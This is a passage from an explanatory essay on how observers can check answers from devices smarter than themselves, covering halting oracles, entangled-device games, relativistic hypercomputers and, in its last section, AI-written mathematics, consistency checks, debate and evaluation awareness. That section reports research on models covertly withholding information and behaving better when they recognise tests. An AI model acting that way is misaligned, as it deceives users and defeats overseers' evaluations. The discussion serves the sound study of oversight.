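If p halts, the devices win each round with probability below 1/2, so they win N rounds in a row with probability below 2^−N. An observer who wants this probability to be at most δ needs log₂(1/δ) rounds, rounded up.

| Wins in a row | Chance of this if p halts |
|---|---|
| 10 | Below one in a thousand |
| 20 | Below one in a million |
| 40 | Below one in a trillion |
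| 100 | Below one in 10^30 |

These limits hold even if the devices remember earlier rounds and confer between rounds, because the observer chooses new questions at random each time. If the observer sends the questions for all the rounds at once, the devices could base each answer on several questions, and the limits are less clear. Lin proved that for the modified games that the compression uses, the chance of winning every round still falls exponentially with the number of rounds. For non-local games in general, the best known limit on that chance in the tensor-product model falls only polynomially.

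As with the test on two graphs, the observer's confidence should also depend on how plausible the claim was beforehand. Suppose the observer initially thinks the odds are a million to one against p running forever, and expects the devices to win every round if it does. Each win then at least doubles the odds in favour of "never halts". After 20 wins the odds are about even, and after 40 they are about a million to one in favour.

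Real devices would make mistakes, so the observer could instead play 100 rounds and accept the claim if the devices win at least 75. If p halts, the chance that they win that many is less than one in three million, while devices that win 90% of their rounds would almost always pass. If the devices win fewer than 75, the observer can't conclude that p halts, because they may just be playing badly.

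This method works because the gap between 1 and 1/2 is wide. As Ji and colleagues explain, William Slofstra had already found a way to turn a program into a game whose value is exactly 1 if and only if the program never halts. But if the program halts, the game's value could be so close to 1 that the observer would not know how many rounds to play. *The NPA hierarchy does not always attain the commuting operator value* (Fanizza, Kroell and colleagues, 2025) proved that no program can always tell whether a game's commuting-operator value is strictly greater than 1/2. It is similarly hard to tell by playing whether a value is exactly 1/2 or just above it.

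### What the observer has to assume instead

After a finite time, the observer could have strong statistical evidence that p never halts, even if no known formal system can prove it. This does not contradict the earlier result that no single method can confirm every true "never halts" answer, because that result was about ordinary computation. Here the observer also uses two physical devices whose best strategies an ordinary program can't find by searching. The observer has to make several assumptions about the devices and about nature, but doesn't have to trust the devices' answers.

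The devices must not communicate between receiving their questions and answering. Two ordinary computers with a hidden radio link could win the CHSH game every time and cheat similarly in other games. The observer can prevent this by putting the devices far apart and requiring quick answers, since no signal travels faster than light. Devices 300,000 kilometres apart would have about one second to reply. The observer must also choose questions that the devices can't predict.

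Besides preventing communication, the observer has to assume that nature allows no correlations stronger than those of the commuting-operator model. Some conceivable correlations would let two devices win the CHSH game every time, even though each device's answers on their own would look like fair coin tosses and could not carry a message. Quantum mechanics does not allow these correlations in either model. If nature did, Lin's limit of 1/2 would no longer apply, and the devices might win even if p halts.

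If nature allows only tensor-product correlations, a long series of wins is still good evidence that p never halts, because those correlations are a subset of the commuting-operator ones. But honest devices might not be able to win. For some programs that never halt, no finite quantum system can win Lin's game more than half the time, since otherwise an ordinary search could confirm every true "never halts" answer, which is impossible. To win those games, the devices would need correlations that no finite quantum system can approximate.

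A genuine halting oracle could therefore fail this test. Suppose the visitors leave two perfect oracles that share no entanglement. The oracles can determine that p never halts and carry out any finite search for a good strategy, but their chance of winning cannot exceed the game's value without entanglement. They also need the right physical connection to prove their answers.

The type of connection determines which answers the devices can prove in polynomial time:

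| What the devices share | What they can prove about a program |
|---|---|
| No entanglement | That it halts within an exponential number of steps |
| Entanglement, in the tensor-product model | That it halts, however long it runs |
| Entanglement, in the commuting-operator model | That it never halts |

The last row does not include the one above it. If nature allows all commuting-operator correlations, winning the game that Ji and colleagues designed for "halts" is no longer reliable evidence that a program halts. For example, the program M that applies the NPA hierarchy to its own game never halts, but devices with these correlations could win its game every time. No other choice of game would work for every program, because the halting problem is not in coRE. To confirm "halts", an observer in such a world would have to run the program or find some other check.

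As with a program checker, the evidence also covers only one answer at a time.

### Imperfect devices and enormous games

Small imperfections might remove the advantage altogether. *A quantum complexity approach to the Kirchberg Embedding Problem* (2021) considers what the devices could prove if their measurements only had to *almost commute*, meaning that their order could make a slight difference, within a tolerance that a program can compute in advance. The paper shows that if the Kirchberg Embedding Problem, an open question about infinite-dimensional algebras, has a positive answer, then an ordinary program could decide every problem in the resulting class. In that case, no game of this kind could prove every true "never halts" answer.

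Noise in the shared particles causes a similar difficulty for the games about "halts". *Nonlocal games with noisy maximally entangled states are decidable* (2021) shows that an ordinary program can settle games in which the devices share only noisy copies of a standard entangled state. Such devices could not prove every true "halts" answer to a polynomial-time observer.

The known constructions are also very large. For their game on which the two models disagree, Ji and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that 10^20 is a safe upper limit on the number of possible questions and answers. Lin describes the question and answer sets as this large, which makes an experiment impractical, and suspects that the games in the 2025 preprint are about the same size. The observer could easily send such questions, since 67 bits are enough to distinguish 10^20 of them. But the builder has to make the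 devices answer every possible question correctly, and Ji and colleagues do not describe a winning strategy.

A much smaller game of this kind would be useful even without any visitors. If two separated devices won it clearly more often than the tensor-product model allows, physicists would know that this model does not fully describe nature. Lin (2026), in *MIPco = coRE*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, notes that there are infinitely many such games but a computer can't find them by brute force. This is because an ordinary program can eventually confirm that the two models give a game the same value, but has no general way to confirm that the values clearly differ.

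Mathematicians can still find such games by proving results about particular examples. Ji and colleagues cite an October 2026 paper by Minbo Gao, Tianshi Yu and Lihong Zhi that gives another explicit game on which the models differ, based on a system of linear equations. They add that they could not survey this and other recent counterexamples in detail because the work is so new and so heavily assisted by AI.

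## Can a physical theory of the device justify trusting it?

So far the observer has had to judge the device by what it does. If the visitors also explained how it works, the observer could test the explanation as physicists test any theory, and trust the answers because the theory implies they are right. Shipman proposed this route in 1998. He wanted a theory that makes uncomputable quantities accessible to experiment and passes its tests, so that people could deduce from it that a particular device computes something uncomputable. The best-developed design of this kind uses general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to give an ordinary computer unlimited time.

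### An endless run in the observer's past

In general relativity, two clocks that take different routes between the same two events can measure different amounts of time. In a *Malament-Hogarth spacetime*, which takes its name from David Malament and Mark Hogarth, the difference can be infinite. A clock on one route would tick forever, yet light from every point on that route can reach a single event, and an observer on another route gets there in a finite time. Earman and Norton (1993), in *Forever is a Day*, asked whether such an observer could know the outcome of a computation with infinitely many steps. The procedure would be simple:

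1. The computer takes the endless route, runs the program, and sends a signal if it halts.
2. The observer takes the short route.
3. If a signal has arrived by the end of the short route, the program halts. If not, it never halts.

Etesi and Németi (2002), in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, designed a version around a slowly rotating black hole. The computer stays outside in a circular orbit while the observer falls in. A rotating black hole has an inner horizon as well as an outer one, and its singularity is a ring, which a falling observer can miss. On a suitable path, the observer reaches the inner horizon after a finite time, and by then can have received a signal from any point in the computer's endless future. A black hole with no rotation or electric charge would not work, because the observer would hit the singularity before the later signals arrived.

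A supertask is the completion of infinitely many steps in a finite time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) credits the term to J. F. Thomson, who in 1954 imagined switching a lamp on and off at ever shorter intervals, infinitely often within two minutes. The instructions do not determine whether the lamp is on at the end. Müller, in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, raised a related dilemma for computers that keep speeding up in this way. Their description either gives them no output state or involves a contradiction. The relativistic computer seems to escape this dilemma because it runs at its normal speed and never reaches an end, and only the observer draws a conclusion.

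Etesi and Németi's main example is a search for a contradiction in ZFC. The observer can check the result if a signal arrives, but has nothing to check if none does. Radiation from near a singularity might resemble a message, so the computer sends its signal in a code chosen in advance. The observer also uses the arrival time to calculate when the computer sent the signal, and therefore which theorem it had just derived. If the clock is imprecise, there are several candidates, but only finitely many, so the observer can check them all.

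### What silence depends on

For silence to mean "never halts", all of these conditions have to hold:

- The spacetime has the right structure.
- The computer never runs out of memory.
- The computer never breaks down or makes a mistake.
- The observer can read a signal however late the computer sends it.

If any of them fails, a program that halts can leave the observer without a signal. The observer can't distinguish that from "it never halts", the one answer nobody can confirm. A comment in *Can somebody explain this to me?* asks how anyone would know that the program never stopped, rather than that the machine failed or the signal was lost.

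The designers can't reverse the code so that a signal means the program never halts, because no step of the computation establishes that. The computer could send regular signals while the program runs, but its light reaches the observer with more and more energy. According to Etesi and Németi, an endless beam of constant frequency would deliver infinite energy. Their design avoids this by sending only a short message. Weaker and weaker signals might avoid it too, at least in classical physics, but the observer would have to detect infinitely many of them.

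In a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, complete information about the world at one moment never determines everything that happens later. In particular, it does not determine what happens at the event where the observer interprets the silence. Many physicists suspect that this cannot happen in nature, a conjecture known as strong cosmic censorship. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) connects the conjecture with computing by arguing that a machine based on classical physics can go beyond Turing machines only if a corresponding relativistic computer exists in a Malament-Hogarth spacetime. Manchak examined the physical objections and the prospects of escaping them in *On the Possibility of Supertasks in General Relativity* (2009). In a later paper, *Malament-Hogarth Machines*, he described a sense in which general relativity allows a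 "machine" that brings about a suitable spacetime, so the observer might not need to find one.

**Memory.** A computer with n bits of memory has only 2^n possible states. After that many steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. Unlimited time therefore doesn't help unless the computer also has unlimited memory. Taranovsky thought that unlimited memory was even less plausible than a computer with 2^(2^100) bits. An infinite store would have infinite mass, so it would either take up infinite space or collapse into a black hole of its own. Even if an infinite universe had room for it, the store's gravity would change the spacetime that the design relies on.

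**Breakdowns.** *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) argues that quantum effects prevent all the standard designs from working. At any temperature above absolute zero, a computer occasionally meets a particle with far more energy than is typical. Such particles are exponentially rare, so a computer that can survive 100 times the typical energy would last for something like e^100, or about 10^43, basic units of time. But a computer that runs forever will almost surely meet a particle that destroys it.

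The black hole makes this worse because black holes slowly evaporate, as Etesi and Németi acknowledged. Somebody would have to sustain the black hole by surrounding it with radiation at its own temperature, and that radiation would eventually destroy the computer in orbit. Anti-de Sitter space, another standard example of a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, has a similar problem, because the computer experiences a constant temperature as it accelerates towards the edge of space.

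Relativity could still give the observer much more computing time. In ordinary flat space, an observer who accelerates ages less than a computer in free fall, but acceleration also makes empty space seem warm. Borsten and Kim show that if the observer can withstand a temperature T for a time τ, the logarithm of the speed-up is at most πTτ in suitable units. At room temperature, one second would allow a speed-up factor with about 50 trillion digits, if the observer could survive the acceleration. This is far too small for the six-state machine described earlier. With any finite limit, the device becomes a counterfeit oracle that simulates each program for N steps and answers "never halts" if the program is still running.

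**Late signals.** The later the computer sends its signal, the shorter the signal is when it reaches the observer, and the less time the observer has to read it. Etesi and Németi quote a formula for the smallest possible error of a clock, (ΔT × t²)^(1/3), where ΔT is how long the clock has to run and t is the Planck time, about 10^−43 seconds. They hoped the observer could keep retuning the clock as ΔT shrank, but the error shrinks more slowly than ΔT and exceeds it once less than a Planck time remains. They admitted that quantum effects of this sort might ruin the design.

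Physicists also disagree about whether the observer would survive. Etesi and Németi relied on calculations by Amos Ori. In one example, crossing the inner horizon of a black hole of ten million solar masses distorts a body by at most one part in 10^55. Borsten and Kim instead appeal to a proposed principle of quantum gravity, which implies that the inner horizon burns up anyone who reaches it. If they are right, the observer could still receive a "halts" signal on the way in, but would die at the inner horizon, the first point at which the absence of a signal would show that the computation never halts. Their case relies partly on conjectures because there is no established theory of quantum gravity, and without one nobody can show that the device would work either.

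### Reading the answers from nature

Another kind of device would draw uncomputable information from nature instead of calculating forever. Shipman's example was the ratio between the half-lives of two kinds of radioactive atom, which experimenters can measure by counting decays. He accepted that the measurement time grows exponentially with the number of digits. Each extra binary digit requires about four times as many decays, so 100 binary digits would require over 10^60 decays, more than a thousand times the number of atoms in the Sun. Davis's premise that no accepted theory gives access to infinitely precise quantities also applies here.

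Such devices face what some philosophers call the *verification problem*. Even if people built one, they could not claim that it goes beyond Turing machines, because they could not verify that it computes an uncomputable function. This argument is convincing if verification means checking the outputs. Shipman proposed testing the theory instead. If a theory implied that the ratio equals the sum of a certain infinite series, experimenters could compare the digits they measure with the digits they can calculate, and rely on the theory for the rest.

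But no theory can predict all the answers that people would want to check. A physical theory with a checkable list of axioms has the same limit as a formal system. If it is always right when it predicts that the device will stay silent, it must miss some programs that never halt. Etesi and Németi make a similar distinction. Their theory is supposed to show that the device gives the right answer, but it does not let anyone work out that answer with pencil and paper. The observer can therefore test the theory only on cases where the answer is already known or can be found in some other way.

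Scientists often trust theories about things they can't observe, so relying on such a theory is not by itself a reason to reject the device. Its dependence on the theory in extreme conditions matters more. Etesi and Németi mention that classical electrodynamics implies that electrons radiate as they orbit a nucleus, which is false according to quantum mechanics. A small error in a theory of electronics rarely affects a calculator, but a tiny chance of failure in each hour would ruin a computer that has to run forever.

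### Physics and mathematical proof

Anatoly Vorobey (1998), replying to Shipman in the mailing-list thread *Church-Turing hypothesis*, objected that mathematicians would never accept a proof of correctness that relies on current physics. They would immediately ask what happens if the physics is wrong. When computer scientists prove a program correct, he wrote, they prove something about an algorithm, without relying on the electrodynamics that makes the computer work. He imagined giving a modern computer, sealed in a box, to the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Cauchy could invent physical theories to explain why the box was always right, but he probably wouldn't regard them as proof that it would always be right in the future.

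A comment in *Can somebody explain this to me?* supports Vorobey with the example of Intel's Pentium chip, which had a division fault. The mathematician who noticed the strange results blamed the chip rather than long division. According to the comment, people mainly trust the algorithm, and trust the chip only as far as they think it carries out the algorithm.

Taranovsky was more optimistic. He imagined a physical theory whose confirmed predictions settled many mathematical questions, including the Riemann hypothesis. Some predictions would imply that ZFC is consistent, and the results would fit together and agree with proofs that people could follow. He expected mathematicians to accept these results as they accept the four colour theorem. Its proof relies on a computer, and he noted that no human had checked all of it.

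In both cases people rely on a machine, but a computer-assisted proof is a finite calculation, so anyone who doubts it can repeat it on different hardware with a different program. A second relativistic computer would be a much weaker check, because if the theory is wrong about endless runs, both computers could fail and neither observer would receive a signal. Even so, Vorobey's objection is too broad for this design, because the computer runs an ordinary algorithm that mathematicians understand. The only things they have to accept on physical grounds are that the computer ran forever without a fault and that any signal it sent would have arrived.

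### Chow's example in numbers

In Chow's example from the first section, a device answers that a search for a contradiction in a strengthened version of ZFC never halts. Chow asked whether this answer should increase confidence in the axioms, in the physical theory behind the device, or in neither.

A calculation with made-up probabilities shows that it can increase both. Suppose the observer initially gives the axioms a 95% chance of being consistent and the device a 50% chance of being sound, and treats these as independent. A sound device always answers correctly, while an unsound one answers "never halts" half the time, whatever the truth is.

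| Axioms | Device | Probability before | Chance of "never halts" | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Sound | 0.475 | 1 | 0.655 |
| Consistent | Unsound | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.328 |
| Inconsistent | Sound | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Inconsistent | Unsound | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.017 |

The total chance of this answer is 0.475 + 0.2375 + 0.0125 = 0.725, and dividing each of these three products by 0.725 gives the last column. Confidence in the axioms rises from 0.95 to about 0.983, and confidence in the device from 0.5 to about 0.655. The observer can't then use the increased confidence in the device to raise confidence in the axioms again, because that would count the same answer twice.

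The result depends on the observer's starting opinions. If they gave the axioms an even chance of being consistent, the answer would raise their probability of consistency to 0.75 but leave their confidence in the device at 0.5. If they were certain that the device was unsound, they would learn nothing from the answer, which was Chow's third possibility.

The effect of the device's answers on confidence also depends on how the device fails. A relativistic computer that has broken down is always silent, so it would answer "never halts" every time. With the original starting probabilities, confidence in the axioms then rises only to about 0.974, and confidence in the device falls slightly, to about 0.487, because silence is certain if the device is broken but only 95% likely if it works. The observer would learn more about the device by testing it on a program known to halt after a very long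 time, because a device that had already broken down would fail to report that the program halted.

### A record without errors

Suppose the device passes such tests for centuries, and the best scientists never catch it in an error. One could argue that belief in a true halting oracle is then justified, and that continued doubt has become a "God-of-the-gaps" position. In religious debate, that phrase describes finding evidence of God in whatever science has not yet explained. Similarly, each time the device passes a test, a sceptic can say that it will fail just beyond that test.

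Doubt about an ordinary computer can fade in a way that the same doubt about a claimed hypercomputer can't. As an earlier section explained, a program can assign probabilities that approach the truth about a multiplier, whether or not it works, but no program can do this for a device that gives yes/no answers on halting. Longer tests do rule out many rivals, the boxes that stop simulating too soon, but fairly simple boxes with much higher limits will survive.

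The doubt is also more reasonable when there is a specific reason for it. A sceptic who merely says that something might go wrong is open to the God-of-the-gaps charge. But Borsten and Kim give a reason to expect a relativistic computer to fail, and a record of successes would not remove that reason unless it also showed that their physics was wrong.

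## How far does the problem carry over to AI systems more capable than their checkers?

An AI system runs on ordinary computers, so a Turing machine with a supply of random digits could reproduce everything it does. The idealised observer could rerun the system, look for every proof it might find and try every attack it might try. Real checkers can't do this because they have less time, money or skill than the system. They are closer to the position of someone testing a weak hypercomputer, which is only faster than ordinary machines.

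The halting problem still limits what an AI company can truthfully claim. An AI system that answers every halting question must get some wrong, because otherwise it would be an ordinary program that decides halting. Unlike Davis's visitors, the company could not claim to have a perfect device without contradicting a theorem, although it could build a system that sometimes declines to answer.

### Claims about flaws in software

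Suppose a bank asks an AI system to review a program. If the system reports an exploitable flaw, it can supply an input that triggers the flaw, and the bank can try this input on a copy of the program. This is like checking "halts" with a halting time. If the system reports no flaw, the bank is in the same position as an observer told "never halts", because another attack might work no matter how many have failed.

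For any program p, we can write a second program that runs p and, if p ever halts, publishes every customer's password. The second program is safe if and only if p never halts. No single method can confirm that p never halts in every case where that is true, so no single method can confirm the safety of every safe program.

The bank has an advantage over the observer, though, because it doesn't have to accept every safe program. It can tell its developers to write code they can prove safe, and reject any code that comes without a proof. Someone who wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true can't swap it for an easier question.

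Even then, a proof covers only the properties that somebody has written down. The bank might have a proof that its program never publishes a password, but an attacker could still work out the passwords from how long the program takes to reject a wrong one.

| Claim by an AI system | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This number is not prime | Two smaller numbers whose product it is | A proof that it is prime |
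| This theorem is true | A formal proof | A formal proof of the opposite |
| This code has an exploitable flaw | An attack that works | A proof that covers every possible attack |
| This code has no exploitable flaw | A proof that covers every possible attack | An attack that works |
| This event has a 30% chance of happening | No single outcome | No single outcome |

### 722 mathematical manuscripts

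On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an AI model that the public can't use. The manuscripts report progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

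Many of the manuscripts come with formal proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites the repository's own figure of roughly 42% of the main results. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. For its much smaller release in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company had helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and taken responsibility for their correctness.

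OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

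In the later article, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Some of the papers are very hard to check by reading. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin".

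AI systems can help with the reading. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports that an AI reviewer called OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

The same notes describe a case that shows how little a clean review proves. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture from 2022, another AI system reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found a second error that broke the proof again. Anyone can check a false step that a reviewer points out, and that step is enough to refute the argument, but a reviewer who finds nothing might have missed the error.

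A company can also announce a result without its certificate. On 26 October OpenAI claimed that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, part of another famous open problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Mathematicians outside the committee had only the claim, much like the audience in Davis's story, except that OpenAI had a proof that somebody could later release.

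### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

A Lean proof confirms a statement written in Lean, but someone still has to check that it is the intended statement. Mistakes in these statements are common. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal. People translated and reviewed all the statements by hand, and AI models then audited them. The models found translation mistakes for 11 papers. For another seven, they found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The dataset paper also mentions a larger collection of 3,604 formal statements, to which contributors had made 511 such corrections.

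The formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof of this using the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to translate their proof into Lean. The model used the correct factors and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. The theorem is therefore true, but the written proof is still false.

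Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's solution, announced in September, to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For example, one estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and therefore proves less. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

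Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is harder than the halting problem, because a translator has to resolve ambiguities that can depend on uncomputable questions. For example, the phrase "the step at which p stops" refers to a number only if the program p halts. But this result is about methods that work for every text. It doesn't show that any particular translation is hard to check, just as the undecidability of halting doesn't prevent people from proving that a particular program runs forever.

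Checking the statement is also much less work than checking the proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites an analysis of another set of AI-written results, in which the statements people had to read were a small fraction of the material Lean had checked. A mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can read its formal statement and the definitions it uses and leave the rest to the checker, but has to check more to learn from the argument or use an intermediate result from the written paper.

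Finally, a valid proof does not show how it was found. OpenAI told journalists that a single AI agent, given a single prompt, had produced nearly every paper. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results.

### Do the system's answers agree with each other?

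Checkers can find errors in an AI system's answers without knowing the right ones by comparing the answers with each other, as the observer did with the device's answers about disguised programs. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* and tested it on three tasks in which people can't easily tell whether an answer is right: evaluating chess positions, predicting events and making legal judgements. A strong chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted sports records that got better and then worse over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

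Paleka and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how bad an inconsistency is by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 55% chance that it won't. A trader could sell it a bet on each outcome, for 60p and 55p, where the winning bet pays £1. The trader would receive £1.15, pay out £1 whatever the weather, and keep 15p. In their tests, forecasters with better consistency scores also tended to make more accurate forecasts, so the scores give some evidence about accuracy before the outcomes are known.

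Training a system to do well on the checks could remove this evidence. A system that gives both rain and no rain a 50% chance every day never offers the trader a profit on this pair of bets, but its forecasts carry no information about the weather. Similarly, the device that answers "halts" to everything passed the and/or checks because its answers were consistent with each other.

People who have a copy of the AI system can question it more strictly than they could the visitors' box. They can start a new copy for each question, so no copy can adjust its answer to fit the others. But identical copies may independently make the same mistake, and their answers will then agree.

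### Debates between AI systems

The theory of competing devices showed that two able opponents can settle very hard questions in front of a limited judge. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, also reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of an image of a handwritten digit. The judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two AI debaters, who saw the whole image and argued for different digits, took turns choosing them.

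The theory assumes the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Checking a step at random would expose the mistake about once in 1,000 debates. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed prover-estimator debate to deal with it. In outline, it works as follows:

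1. The *prover* breaks its claim down into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks a smaller claim and argues that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues in the same way about that claim, until it is simple enough for the judge to check.

The estimator can show that the argument is unconvincing without finding the wrong step. In the example above, it could give each of the 1,000 steps a 0.999 probability of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is then only about 37%. To win, the prover would have to pick a step for which 0.999 is clearly the wrong probability, and it can't reliably do that if it can't tell the good steps from the bad one. The honest side therefore needs about as much computing power as its opponent, rather than far more.

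This result assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. A long chain of steps does not meet this assumption. If the estimator assigns each step a probability of 0.9999 instead of 0.999, the chance that all 1,000 are right becomes about 90%. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that holds up despite slight doubts about many steps, and there may be true claims for which nobody has one.

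Experiments with real judges moderately support debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Two AI debaters who had the text argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10% compared with advice from a single AI system.

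In both experiments, the researchers could score the judges because they already had what they considered the right answers. In the first, the debaters' advantage also came mostly from being able to read the story, not from reasoning far better than the judges. It is less clear how well debate would work if the judge could not follow the debaters' reasoning.

### When a system can recognise a test

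Random checks can help people decide whether to trust an AI system's unchecked answers, but only for the kind of task they sample. Suppose a company uses an AI system for a large number of similar tasks, picks 300 of the results at random and finds no errors. If the system were wrong at least 1% of the time, the chance of finding none would be less than 5%. This calculation doesn't apply to questions that nobody can check, because they can't be part of the sample.

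There is also reason to expect the system to perform differently on questions whose answers its developers know, because they can train it to answer those correctly. On other questions, they can only reward answers that look right to them, so training may make its mistakes more convincing instead of rarer.

The record is even less reliable if a system can recognise tests, because the system could behave well only when somebody is likely to check. The box that simulates each program for N steps passes its tests without recognising them, because no one can run a program for long enough to catch it. An AI system may be able to recognise tests from clues such as artificial wording or an implausible situation.

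Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The score amounts to the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison score was 0.92.

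Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its users. In their tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they found that models took fewer covert actions when they wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. So the rate may have fallen partly because the model recognised the tests, and it could be higher in real use.

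Checkers can reduce this problem by choosing which answers to check after the system has given them. The system then has no separate test to detect, because any real task might be checked later. It may still detect which tasks are hard to check and behave differently on those.

### How many useful claims can people check?

An optimist can argue that people can check most of the claims they need, if they are willing to put in the resources. They can test a machine, run a drug trial, or ask for code that comes with a proof. AI systems are also making some checks much less work. By 2 October 2026, a single AI system had produced formal proofs for 40 of the 50 theorem statements in the *Annals of Mathematics* dataset. People don't need to trust a system that can supply such proofs.

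A model that needs a few hours of computing for each result can produce papers much faster than mathematicians can read them. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant to him and only one with a Lean proof. He thought it would take time for mathematicians to accept the results. More formal proofs would help, since a computer can check thousands of them.

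Formal proofs help much less with claims that nobody can state exactly. If an AI system recommends an economic policy, people can check its calculations and some of its evidence, but they may learn whether the advice was good only years after following it, if at all. The claim that an AI system will never deliberately harm its users is even harder to check. Like the claim that a program never halts, it covers an unlimited number of future situations, and nobody has a definition of harm precise enough to use in a proof. People can examine the system's internal workings, which they couldn't do with a sealed box, but they don't yet understand those workings well enough to predict everything the system will do.

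The optimist's argument therefore seems strong for mathematics and for software with precise requirements, but weak for broad claims about how an AI system will behave. A developer can reject a proof that fails Lean's check. If nobody can prove that a system's future behaviour will be safe, the developer has to decide whether to release it based on tests that cover only some situations and that the system may recognise as tests.
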